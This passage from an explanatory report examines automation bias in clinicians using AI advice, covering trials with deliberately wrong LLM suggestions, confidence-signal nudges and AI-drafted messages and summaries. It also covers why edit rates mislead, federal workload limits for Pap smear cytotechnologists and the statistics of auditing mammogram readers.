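(score with correct AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with correct human advice − score with wrong human advice)

If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points whether it came from an AI or a person, the difference between the two would be zero, and Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If wrong human advice lowered scores by only 5 points, the other 9 would be due to automation. A fifth group given no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none, which the Lahore trial could not establish either.

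In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used nearly this design with chest X-rays. They gave physicians advice that was sometimes wrong and labelled it as coming from either an AI system or a human radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses worse under both labels, which supports Zwaan and colleagues. A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice and found that physicians were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Some doctors may therefore give AI advice slightly more weight. Neither study tested advice from a language model, so the findings may not apply to the fluent text that the Lahore physicians read.

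A misdiagnosed patient is no better off if the doctor would have believed the same wrong advice from a colleague, but the difference matters for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI make sense if doctors trust software too much, but if they tend to believe wrong advice from any source, they need better ways to check all advice. Even if doctors trust software no more than they trust people, software can do more damage because it may offer an opinion on every case, while a colleague offers one only occasionally.

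The Lahore physicians also did not record an answer of their own before they could see the advice, so the trial could not measure automation bias by Goddard's strict definition, which counts only correct first judgements that the software changed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning, Rodman and colleagues, recorded first answers in one group. It tested a customized version of GPT-4 with 70 US physicians and did not plant errors. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis before answering. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. The falls are close to what Goddard's definition counts, although a physician could lose a point without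 having been entirely right before.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that physicians' answers influenced the AI. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when physicians entered their answers first, even though the system was supposed to analyse the case independently. An employer who recorded how often the two agreed would therefore count many cases in which the software had merely repeated the doctor's opinion.

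### A traffic light for AI advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. This time both groups got the same flawed advice, but one group also got a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide as before.

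The nudge had two parts. One was an accuracy anchor, a line at the top of the advice panel with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. The other was a coloured signal for each case. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences describes how three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The average of the three ratings set the colour:

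- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident, and even then a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, an average confidence of 75% would produce a red signal and an average of 90% an orange one.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helps, but the benefit could be very small or nearly as large as the whole loss in the first trial. The two trials used different models and different physicians, so their results don't show that the nudge recovers about half of that loss.

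The trial also tested the accuracy anchor and the coloured signal together, so it is unclear which one worked. The anchor is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more willing to override advice in general (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory) but cannot improve their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice (d′). The coloured signal varies from case to case, so it can raise d′ as well, but partly by supplying another automated opinion. A physician who distrusts red advice and accepts the rest may score higher without examining the patient's details any more closely.

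An error that all three models miss gets a green light, which would reassure the physician when scrutiny is needed. The trial's deliberate errors may also have been easier for the models to recognize than the mistakes models make naturally, because different models are likely to share some blind spots. A hospital that wanted to use such signals would need to test them on real errors from its own software.

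### Biased predictions and explanations

Diagnostic software misled doctors in a large trial before language models did. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of software that estimated whether a patient's breathing failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The trial ran between April 2022 and January 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each was meant to judge two vignettes without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

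The biased models relied on irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. With a biased model, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age but not evidence of pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heatmap could therefore have realized that the prediction was worthless.

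| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Clinicians in this trial did worse with bad advice than with none, which the first Lahore trial could not show because it had no baseline without AI. The harm was much larger than the benefit. On these figures, a model without explanations would raise average accuracy only if fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)).

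Explanations recovered only about two points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the result weakens the FDA's argument that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can see what it is based on. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, so many of them had little reason to look for such bias.

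Written explanations may work better than heatmaps, but their effect depends on the format. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, perhaps because a reader can find the step that fails. A list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement, especially if it came with an explanation. Asking reviewers for their own answer first may therefore reduce automation bias as well as making it measurable, though it takes up time the software was supposed to save.

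### Wrong replies to patients' messages

Checking a draft is less clear-cut than checking a diagnosis because the mistake could be anywhere in the text, or could be an omission. In 2025, Biro and colleagues simulated this task with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with an AI-drafted reply to each, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

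Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed that error.

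On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. A hospital that surveyed these doctors about the tool would have got misleadingly favourable results.

The study also shows that doctors can edit a draft without correcting its error. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each draft, at least 20% of the doctors must have changed something and still left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. An employer who used edit logs to find doctors who approve drafts without reading them would not flag these doctors.

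Four errors per doctor are far too few to rate individual doctors. The average across 20 doctors is somewhat more reliable, but it depends on which errors the researchers chose. Missing a misspelled drug name may matter little if the patient can still tell which drug the doctor means, but missing the error in the case of the child with ketoacidosis could lead to the child's death.

### Hospital summaries that needed less editing

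*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with summaries that clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York had written for the same patients. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that says what happened during the stay. The study used 100 admissions from December 2023. Ten residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, edited both versions to improve them without being told which one came from the AI. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary.

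The residents changed an average of 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Eight senior doctors, who also did not know who had written the originals, then compared the edited versions. They found the AI versions more complete and about as concise and easy to follow, but worse on confabulations (false or invented statements). On confabulations, they preferred the version first written by a clinician in 52 of 200 comparisons (26%) and the AI version in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

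Residents edited the AI drafts less, and Small and colleagues concluded from this that the AI drafts were of higher quality. The AI drafts may have been more complete, but the same residents left more errors in them than in the clinicians' versions. They could have edited the AI text less because it needed less work, because it looked finished, or both. Small and colleagues list automation bias among the possible causes of the extra errors, along with the short time limit and the design of the software. Nobody counted the errors in the drafts before editing, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate that would help choose between these explanations.

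Some of the faults are also out of date. The software used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not process a whole hospital record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries and often confused the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround. NYU Langone has since added a link from every fact in a draft to the original note, and planned a randomized trial of the tool's effects on note quality and writing time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Links make checking faster, but they help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the draft has no link.

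### Why a low edit rate does not mean high quality

Hospitals like edit rates because software can calculate them for every draft without a reference standard. An edit rate can mean the share of drafts that a reviewer changes at all, or the share of the text that changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers often assess AI-drafted replies by edit distance, which measures how much of the text changes.

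Small and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Their edit rate is:

Levenshtein distance ÷ number of characters in the longer version

The formula weights every character equally. Changing "stop warfarin" to "start warfarin" takes three single-character edits, which gives an edit rate of about 0.15% in a 2,000-character summary. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and confusing the two instructions could cause a stroke or a serious bleed. A doctor who rewrites two paragraphs in a more personal style might reach 30% without changing any medical facts.

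The AI drafts at NYU were also longer, averaging 282 words against 226 for the clinicians' summaries. Residents made about 617 character changes to each AI draft and 782 to each clinician's summary, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the gap in edit rates therefore comes from the greater length of the AI drafts. The researchers also measured how much editing changed the meaning of each text, using a language model that represents texts as points in a mathematical space. The change was 2.4% for AI drafts and 4.9% for clinicians' summaries, so length was probably not the whole explanation. But like the edit rate, this measure can miss an important change, since two long summaries that differ only in one instruction about warfarin would still be rated very similar.

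Even a perfect measure of meaningful edits would not show how many errors remain. Suppose two clinics each review 100 drafts, and the doctors in both correct 9 errors and make harmless changes to 11 other drafts. Both clinics have an edit rate of 20%. If the first clinic's software made 10 errors, one remains. If the second clinic's software made 30, 21 remain, and patients or other doctors may act on them.

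Unused drafts can distort the edit rate further. If doctors discard the worst drafts and write their own text, as some in the Stanford pilot may have done, the remaining drafts will need less editing and the software will look better than it is. The patient message pilots in the scoping review showed a similar pattern, with low use of the drafts and edits needed on nearly every draft before a clinician could send it. A high edit rate isn't a reliable sign of careful checking either, because it may reflect poor drafts or a difference in style. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts could add editing work in some cases.

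An employer can still use edit rates to decide whose notes to check. If a doctor's rate suddenly falls while the rates of colleagues with the same software and similar patients stay the same, somebody should check a sample of that doctor's notes, including the sentences the doctor didn't edit. A target for edit rates would be harder to defend, because it would reward doctors for accepting drafts if it favored low rates, or for changing words if it favored high ones.

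### What vignettes leave out

Most randomized trials of language models for diagnosis have used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. With fixed cases, every doctor gets the same wrong advice, but the cases leave out several things that affect how carefully a doctor checks it.

Errors were much more common in the experiments than most reviewers would find at work. They affected half of the cases for the physicians who got flawed advice in Lahore, half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, 22% of Biro and colleagues' drafts and 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. At the University of California, Davis, about 5% of the drafts that physicians assessed contained an error that risked serious harm. Reviewers tend to check less carefully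 when errors are rare, so the experiments could overstate how well they perform at work, as laboratory reading did for the mammogram readers in Evans and colleagues' study.

The lack of real stakes probably has the opposite effect. A wrong answer on a vignette harms no patient, so participants may take less care than they would in practice. They also can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a nurse what happened overnight. The hospital doctors who edit discharge summaries usually know the patient already, whereas the NYU residents had ten minutes with the record of a patient they may never have met. Real reviewers might therefore catch errors that trial participants would miss.

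Workload is harder to assess, because none of these trials compared doctors who had plenty of time with doctors who had little. The Lahore physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, more than many clinics allow, and presumably had no patients waiting. NYU's three-minute limit applied to both kinds of summary, so it can't show what a longer limit would have changed. An editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' trial, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warned that ordinary time pressure would probably add to the errors from automation bias. That is plausible, but the general evidence on time pressure is ambiguous.

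Physicians in a trial also know that researchers will examine their answers, but they have no daily quota, and their pay and promotion don't depend on the result. Their situation is closer to working for an employer who audits accuracy than for one who rewards speed. The physicians in these trials still accepted many wrong outputs, so knowing that their work will be checked is evidently not enough to prevent automation bias. The trials can't show whether it reduces the bias, because everyone's answers were open to the same scrutiny. Testing that would require experiments that vary how accountable people are.

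## Pap smear screening with computer-selected fields and limits on daily slides

Unlike those trials, a small study of Pap smear screening varied how fast readers had to work. This screening is also unusual because US law requires laboratories to track each reader's speed in order to limit it.

For a Pap smear, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist trained to recognize abnormal cells, then examines the slide for cancer and for changes that could become cancer. A slide typically holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, and only a few may be abnormal. A pathologist checks the slides that the cytotechnologist finds abnormal, but most slides called normal are not rechecked.

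The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, scans the slide and picks 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine first. It picks them by features such as the size and staining of the cell nuclei. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as normal. If any looks abnormal, they must examine the whole slide, which is called a full manual review. A competing system, FocalPoint, picks ten fields.

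A cytotechnologist can miss an abnormality because the system left it out of the chosen fields or because they saw it and thought it was normal. In one earlier trial of the ThinPrep system, most missed abnormalities were visible in at least one chosen field. Those misses are not automation bias in the strict sense, since the system had selected a field that showed the abnormality. But a cytotechnologist who never looks beyond the chosen fields is relying on the system to have found every abnormality.

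### Federal limits on speed

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed by wrongly reassuring Pap results. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) reports that some of the laboratories involved had workloads of about 200 slides a day or more, all read without computer help. Congress passed a law on laboratory quality in 1988, and regulations that followed in 1993 set a limit of 100 slides a day. The pathologist Ann Moriarty said in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) that the original numbers had no scientific backing. The reference site PathologyOutlines lists lower daily limits of 32 slides for the United Kingdom, 70 for Australia and 80 for Canada.

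The current rules are in section 493.1274 of the federal health regulations, which the eCFR publishes online. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work for all employers, or take less than eight hours to do so. For a shorter day, the ceiling is:

hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who screens for four hours can therefore examine 50 slides. The ceiling "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

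A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each cytotechnologist based on accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months. To check accuracy, a qualified colleague re-examines at least 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists called normal, including some from patients at higher risk, before the results go out. The supervisor also compares the cytotechnologist's readings of abnormal slides with the supervisor's own, and the laboratory compares each person's results with its overall figures.

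Most employers who record how long each case takes want that time to fall, as in Cigna's productivity dashboard for medical directors, but cytotechnologists break the rules if they work too fast. If a cytotechnologist exceeds the daily limit, the laboratory has to rescreen all of that day's slides, according to Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton also interviewed. The 10% check is also unusual because it covers slides on which the reader raised no concern, unlike an audit of overrides or disagreements.

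The system is less strict in practice. Bredt, who estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit equal to the maximum, had never inspected a laboratory that had noticed its own breaches. Laboratories can also treat the maximum as a target. At a federal advisory committee meeting in 2012, William Crabtree, who directed a training programme for cytotechnologists, described a cytotechnologist whose laboratory threatened dismissal for failing to reach its upper screening rate. This is a single second-hand account, recorded in minutes published by the CDC, the US public health agency. But the FDA had already warned laboratories, in a 2010 safety notice, never to use the maximum as an expectation for daily productivity.

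### Counting a day's slides

The 2010 notice also standardized how laboratories count slides. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist examines only the computer-selected fields, and as one and a half if a full manual review follows. A slide read entirely without the system counts as one. The table shows one of the FDA's example days.

| Type of slide | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
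| Conventional Pap smear, read manually | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Liquid-based slide, read manually | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Chosen fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Chosen fields, then full manual review | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| All slides | 115 | | 95 |

The cytotechnologist has examined 115 slides, which count as 95 toward the limit. That is allowed only if the work took at least 7.6 hours (95 × 8 ÷ 100).

If a cytotechnologist reads every slide with the imaging system, the day's count is the number of slides × (0.5 + the share that get a full manual review). They can therefore read up to 200 slides a day if none need a full review, but only about 143 if 20% do. Near the daily limit, this gives cytotechnologists a reason to avoid full reviews, because each one uses as much of the limit as reading two more slides by computer-selected fields alone. Counting every slide equally would remove that incentive but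 allow no extra time for difficult slides.

The figure of 200 comes from the manufacturer's trial with eight cytotechnologists. The fastest screened for only 4.2 hours a day, and the trial's analysts scaled the result up to eight hours to get an average of 230 slides a day. Elsheikh (2012), a pathologist who presented these figures to the advisory committee, calculated what 200 slides a day would mean in an ordinary laboratory. Each slide would get 144 seconds. Handling the slide and using the computer take 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

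### A faster pace at one laboratory

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three cytotechnologists at an Indianapolis laboratory for eight weeks. The three had 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience and screened 9,667 slides in total. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to try to go about 15% faster, but told them that this was not a quota. The cytotechnologists' colleagues rescreened every slide.

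| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides found abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed abnormalities, relative to abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

By the FDA's count, the usual pace equals about 66 slides a day and the fastest about 83. In the last phase, the cytotechnologists averaged 6.7 hours of screening a day, and the limit for that many hours is about 84 slides. Accuracy therefore seems to have fallen even though the average pace was still within the limit.

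The evidence for this fall is weaker than the table suggests. Elsheikh and colleagues list 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 in the last phase, which would be 9.7% rather than 8.3%, but their figures for the three cytotechnologists add up to 267, or 8.6%. The drop from 10.4% is probably real if 267 is right, but could easily be chance if 300 is. The rise in missed abnormalities, from 11 to 21, was not statistically significant. The researchers then tripled both numbers because an earlier study had found that rescreening catches only about 30% of misses. This made the rise significant, but tripling the observed misses does not add any evidence.

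Other results fit the idea that the cytotechnologists had become more reluctant to call a slide abnormal, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion. The laboratory tested slides with borderline changes for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The share testing positive rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, probably because the cytotechnologists were passing over the less obvious cases.

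The cytotechnologists described much the same thing in interviews. They set themselves quotas that nobody required, and two used a timer. They stopped looking outside the chosen fields, although their laboratory normally encouraged it, and ignored subtle signs that would usually have prompted a full review. They thought less about patients, felt guilty about it and did not believe they could keep up the pace. A request to work faster was enough to make them rely more on the fields the system chose.

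The first study had a very small sample of three people and no comparison group working at the usual pace. A second study had the same design but used FocalPoint and three other cytotechnologists. As their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, full manual reviews fell from 38% to 19% of slides, and abnormal findings from 15.5% to 10.5%, according to Elsheikh. The second result makes luck a less likely explanation, though the study has the same weaknesses as the first.

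Elsheikh and colleagues also suspect that the cytotechnologists were less careful because they knew that someone would rescreen every slide. If so, rescreening slides to measure accuracy can also lower it, because people rely on the second reader to catch their mistakes. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work, where most slides called normal have no second reader.

A supervisor also learns little about any one person from a 10% check. At the usual pace, a cytotechnologist would screen about 10,500 slides in 120 working days, and on this study's figures a 10% rescreen would find about four misses. At the error rate of the fastest phase, it would find about seven. A supervisor could not confidently distinguish the two error rates from these counts, which may be one reason why so few cytotechnologists have a personal limit below the maximum. Comparing abnormal slides with the supervisor's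 reading doesn't solve this problem, because the supervisor never sees the missed slides that way.

### Lower limits and the laboratories' objections

An American Society of Cytopathology task force, chaired by Elsheikh, published its own limits in 2011. Elsheikh (2015) explains the main ones. A laboratory's cytotechnologists should average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, under which 100 slides with 20 full reviews count as 70 (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5). Nobody should screen Pap slides for more than seven hours a day. Of the slides read with an imaging system, at least 15% should get a full manual review, or twice the percentage of abnormal slides if that is higher.

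Requiring a minimum share of full reviews counteracts the incentive to skip them. A cytotechnologist could meet the minimum by choosing slides at random, but unlike random overrides, which are usually mistakes, random full reviews might still find abnormalities.

Laboratories have several arguments for a higher pace. Cytotechnologists are scarce, and if each one reads fewer slides, patients may wait longer and pay more. One member of the advisory committee pointed out that laboratories are businesses with profit targets, and another said nobody had shown that any laboratory was exceeding the legal limits. FDA officials said their trials had found no difference in accuracy between manual and computer-assisted screening. Bredt told Paxton that some pathologists and medical directors think certain cytotechnologists might work better with higher limits because they get into a rhythm.

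The cost argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many laboratories would have to slow down. The American Society for Clinical Pathology, or ASCP (2012), cited a survey in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported fewer than 70 slides a day and only three reported more than 90. Lower limits would have cost most of these laboratories little. However, Elsheikh told the committee that the surveys the task force used had missed the large commercial laboratories, which read most of the country's Pap tests and set higher targets.

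The committee agreed that lower limits might improve quality but could also raise costs, delay results and affect access. It recommended standard criteria for setting personal limits, to discourage laboratories from treating the maximum as the expected workload. The federal limit is still 100 slides a day. New York's limit is 80 Pap slides, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for a cytotechnologist with a good record of accuracy. In August 2026 the state proposed replacing both figures with a general maximum of 100, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). Supervisors would still set personal limits, but cytotechnologists would no longer need a good record to go above 80.

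### Digital slides and AI

Newer systems replace the microscope with a screen. Hologic, which makes the ThinPrep system, also sells the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which photographs the whole slide. A neural network selects the cells that seem most relevant and shows them in a gallery. The main gallery has five rows of six images, with six more available for each row. The cytotechnologist must review the entire gallery and can also look around the rest of the digital slide. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the cytotechnologist should examine the glass slide under a microscope.

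The old limit still applies, because federal rules require laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices. Under Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), each digital review counts as half a slide, and a full review of the glass slide adds one. A cytotechnologist who reviews 180 cases on screen only and six both on screen and on glass has therefore reviewed 99 slides (180 × 0.5 + 6 × 1.5) by this count.

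With the older system, any abnormal field led to a full manual review, which raised the slide's count to 1.5. A cytotechnologist using Genius can search the whole digital slide and still count it as only half a slide. This removes a disincentive to search further, but the daily limit then allows no extra time for a difficult case unless the cytotechnologist goes back to the glass slide.

Hologic supports the limit of 200 cases with a trial in which 12 cytotechnologists reviewed 1,994 digital slides. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The fastest caught 92.3% of abnormal slides and cleared 93.8% of normal ones, while the slowest caught 98.0% but cleared only 72.6%. Across all 12, speed was almost unrelated to the share of abnormal slides caught, and Hologic found no sign that review time affected accuracy.

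That comparison is between different people, each working at their own pace. A naturally fast reader may be as accurate as a slow one, but both could get worse if hurried, as seems to have happened in Indianapolis. About 36% of the trial's slides were abnormal, compared with roughly 10% in Indianapolis, and readers tend to miss more when abnormalities are rare.

Cytotechnologists and pathologists working with Genius caught 81.5% of high-grade changes and cancers, compared with 74.0% with a microscope alone, though they cleared slightly fewer of the other slides. At one of the four laboratories, however, the share of all abnormal slides caught fell from 93.2% to 87.7% with Genius.

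Digital systems may also save time without shortening the examination. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues compared Genius with the older imager at a commercial laboratory in Dallas and linked substantial efficiencies to moving fewer glass slides. Elsheikh calculated that handling took 48 of the 144 seconds available for each slide at 200 a day. Without handling, and with 43 seconds still going to computer work, a cytotechnologist would have 101 seconds to examine each case. Six of the 12 cytotechnologists in Hologic's trial had a median time longer than that, so a laboratory that turned the 200-case limit into a target would have to hurry at least half of them, even if none of them took breaks.

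## Mammogram readers, their individual audits and wrong AI scores

Breast screening programmes judge mammogram readers mainly by their results. A reader examines X-rays of a woman's breasts and decides whether to recall her for more tests or let her wait for her next routine screen. Programmes were auditing these decisions long before AI, but the audits show less about one reader's accuracy than one might expect from so much data. AI can make the audits even harder to interpret.

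### What the audits measure

In England, two people read every mammogram, and a third reader or a small panel can decide if they disagree. *Breast screening*, the national guidance on image reading, expects each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. At least 4,000 must be screening cases, and the reader must be the first to read 1,500. A national database gives readers these figures about their own work every year:

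- The recall rate is the share of women the reader recommended for recall.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of women per 1,000 whom the reader recommended for recall and who had cancer.
- The positive predictive value is the share of the women recommended for recall who had cancer.
- The discrepant rate covers cancers that the programme found although this reader had not recommended recall.

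A chart plots each reader's cancer detection rate against their recall rate, and the national averages divide it into quarters. Readers who find more cancers than average with fewer recalls don't need to change anything. Those who find fewer cancers and recall fewer women should review the cancers they missed and consider recalling more. Readers who find fewer cancers despite recalling more women need a training package. Because the chart uses both rates, nobody can look good by recalling everyone or no one. Readers should use only their results as first reader, presumably because a second reader may know what the first one decided.

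Readers discuss their figures at an annual appraisal, according to *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*. Neither document sets a target time per case.

A cancer that both readers miss may later be found as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next is due. Women in England are screened every three years. *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* sets limits on interval cancers for whole services rather than individual readers, and advises using at least three years of data because the numbers are small.

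In the United States, federal rules (eCFR) require each facility to calculate every radiologist's recall rate, cancer detection rate and positive predictive value at least once a year. The rules set no pass mark, so radiologists compare their results with ranges that experts consider acceptable. The table lists the US ranges used by Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall.

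| | England (standards for services) | United States (ranges for radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Under 9% at a first screen, under 4% at later screens | 5% to 12% |
| Cancers found | At least as many invasive cancers as expected for the women's ages | At least 2.5 per 1,000 |
| Cancers missed | Invasive interval cancers under 0.65, 1.40 and 1.65 per 1,000 in the first, second and third years | Sensitivity above 75% |
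| False alarms | At least 8% of women recalled at a first screen have cancer, and 24% at later screens | Specificity of 88% to 95% |

Onega and colleagues thought these US ranges were probably out of date, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) has since updated them. England has also tightened its standards. *Breast screening supporting information* states that the acceptable recall rate at later screens used to be anything under 7%. It also warns that if a very high share of recalled women have cancer, the service may be recalling only the obvious cases and missing small cancers.

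US radiologists fall outside the acceptable range for recalls more often than for detection. In BCSC's *Performance Measures*, which draws on US screening registries, 96.4% of the 165 radiologists who read three-dimensional mammograms had an acceptable detection rate, but only 71.5% had an acceptable recall rate.

### Fourteen cancers a year

Screening in England found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). A reader with the minimum number of first reads would therefore see 13 or 14 of these cancers in a year:

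1,500 × 9.0 ÷ 1,000 = 13.5

Suppose a reader finds 14 cancers in 1,500 first reads, a rate of 9.3 per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 16 per 1,000, so the reader could be much worse or much better than average. Three years of similar results, with 41 cancers in 4,500 reads, would narrow the interval to 6.5 to 12.4 per 1,000. Sensitivity is just as uncertain. If the reader recommended recall for 12 of 14 women with cancer, sensitivity would be 86%, with an interval from 60% to 96%.

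The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* suggests auditing 12 months of data and says worrying patterns may call for retraining. Reviewing the missed cancers is useful however few there are, but a pattern in one year's figures could easily be due to chance.

The problem is worse in the United States, where the minimum is 480 mammograms a year, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*. A radiologist who read that many would find about 2.8 cancers a year at the average detection rate in Onega and colleagues' study, 5.8 per 1,000. That radiologist would have a 23% chance of finding one or none in a year, and would then fall below the minimum detection rate of 2.5 per 1,000 by luck alone. Onega and colleagues included only radiologists who had read at least 1,000 of the newer three-dimensional mammograms during the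 study, which left 84 of the 525 radiologists.

Recalls are common enough to measure well. A reader who recalls 60 of 1,500 women has a recall rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1% to 5.1%. This gives a programme firm evidence about whether a reader recalls too many women, but its evidence about whether they miss cancers is weak and often late.

This imbalance could encourage automation bias. Recalling a woman when the AI has marked nothing raises the reader's recall rate immediately, but if the reader accepts the AI's result and she has cancer, the mistake may not be discovered until she develops symptoms. A reader who worries about their figures therefore has some reason to accept the result. Concern for patients and fear of missing a cancer are reasons to recall her, and it is unclear whether they outweigh the worry about figures.

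### PERFORMS test sets

*Look how far we have come* points out that clinical audits can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader. To address this, the UK requires all its breast screening readers to take a test called PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that a new set of 60 cases comes out twice a year, with a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. If 20 of every 60 cases showed cancer, a reader would see 40 cancers a year in the test, about three times as many as in the minimum number of first reads required each year.

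The organizers and a panel of experienced radiologists choose the cases from old, anonymized mammograms and use biopsy reports to mark where each cancer is, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. Readers view the images at their own workplace and enter their findings on a website. Everyone reads the same cases, so no reader can score higher by having patients who are easier to diagnose.

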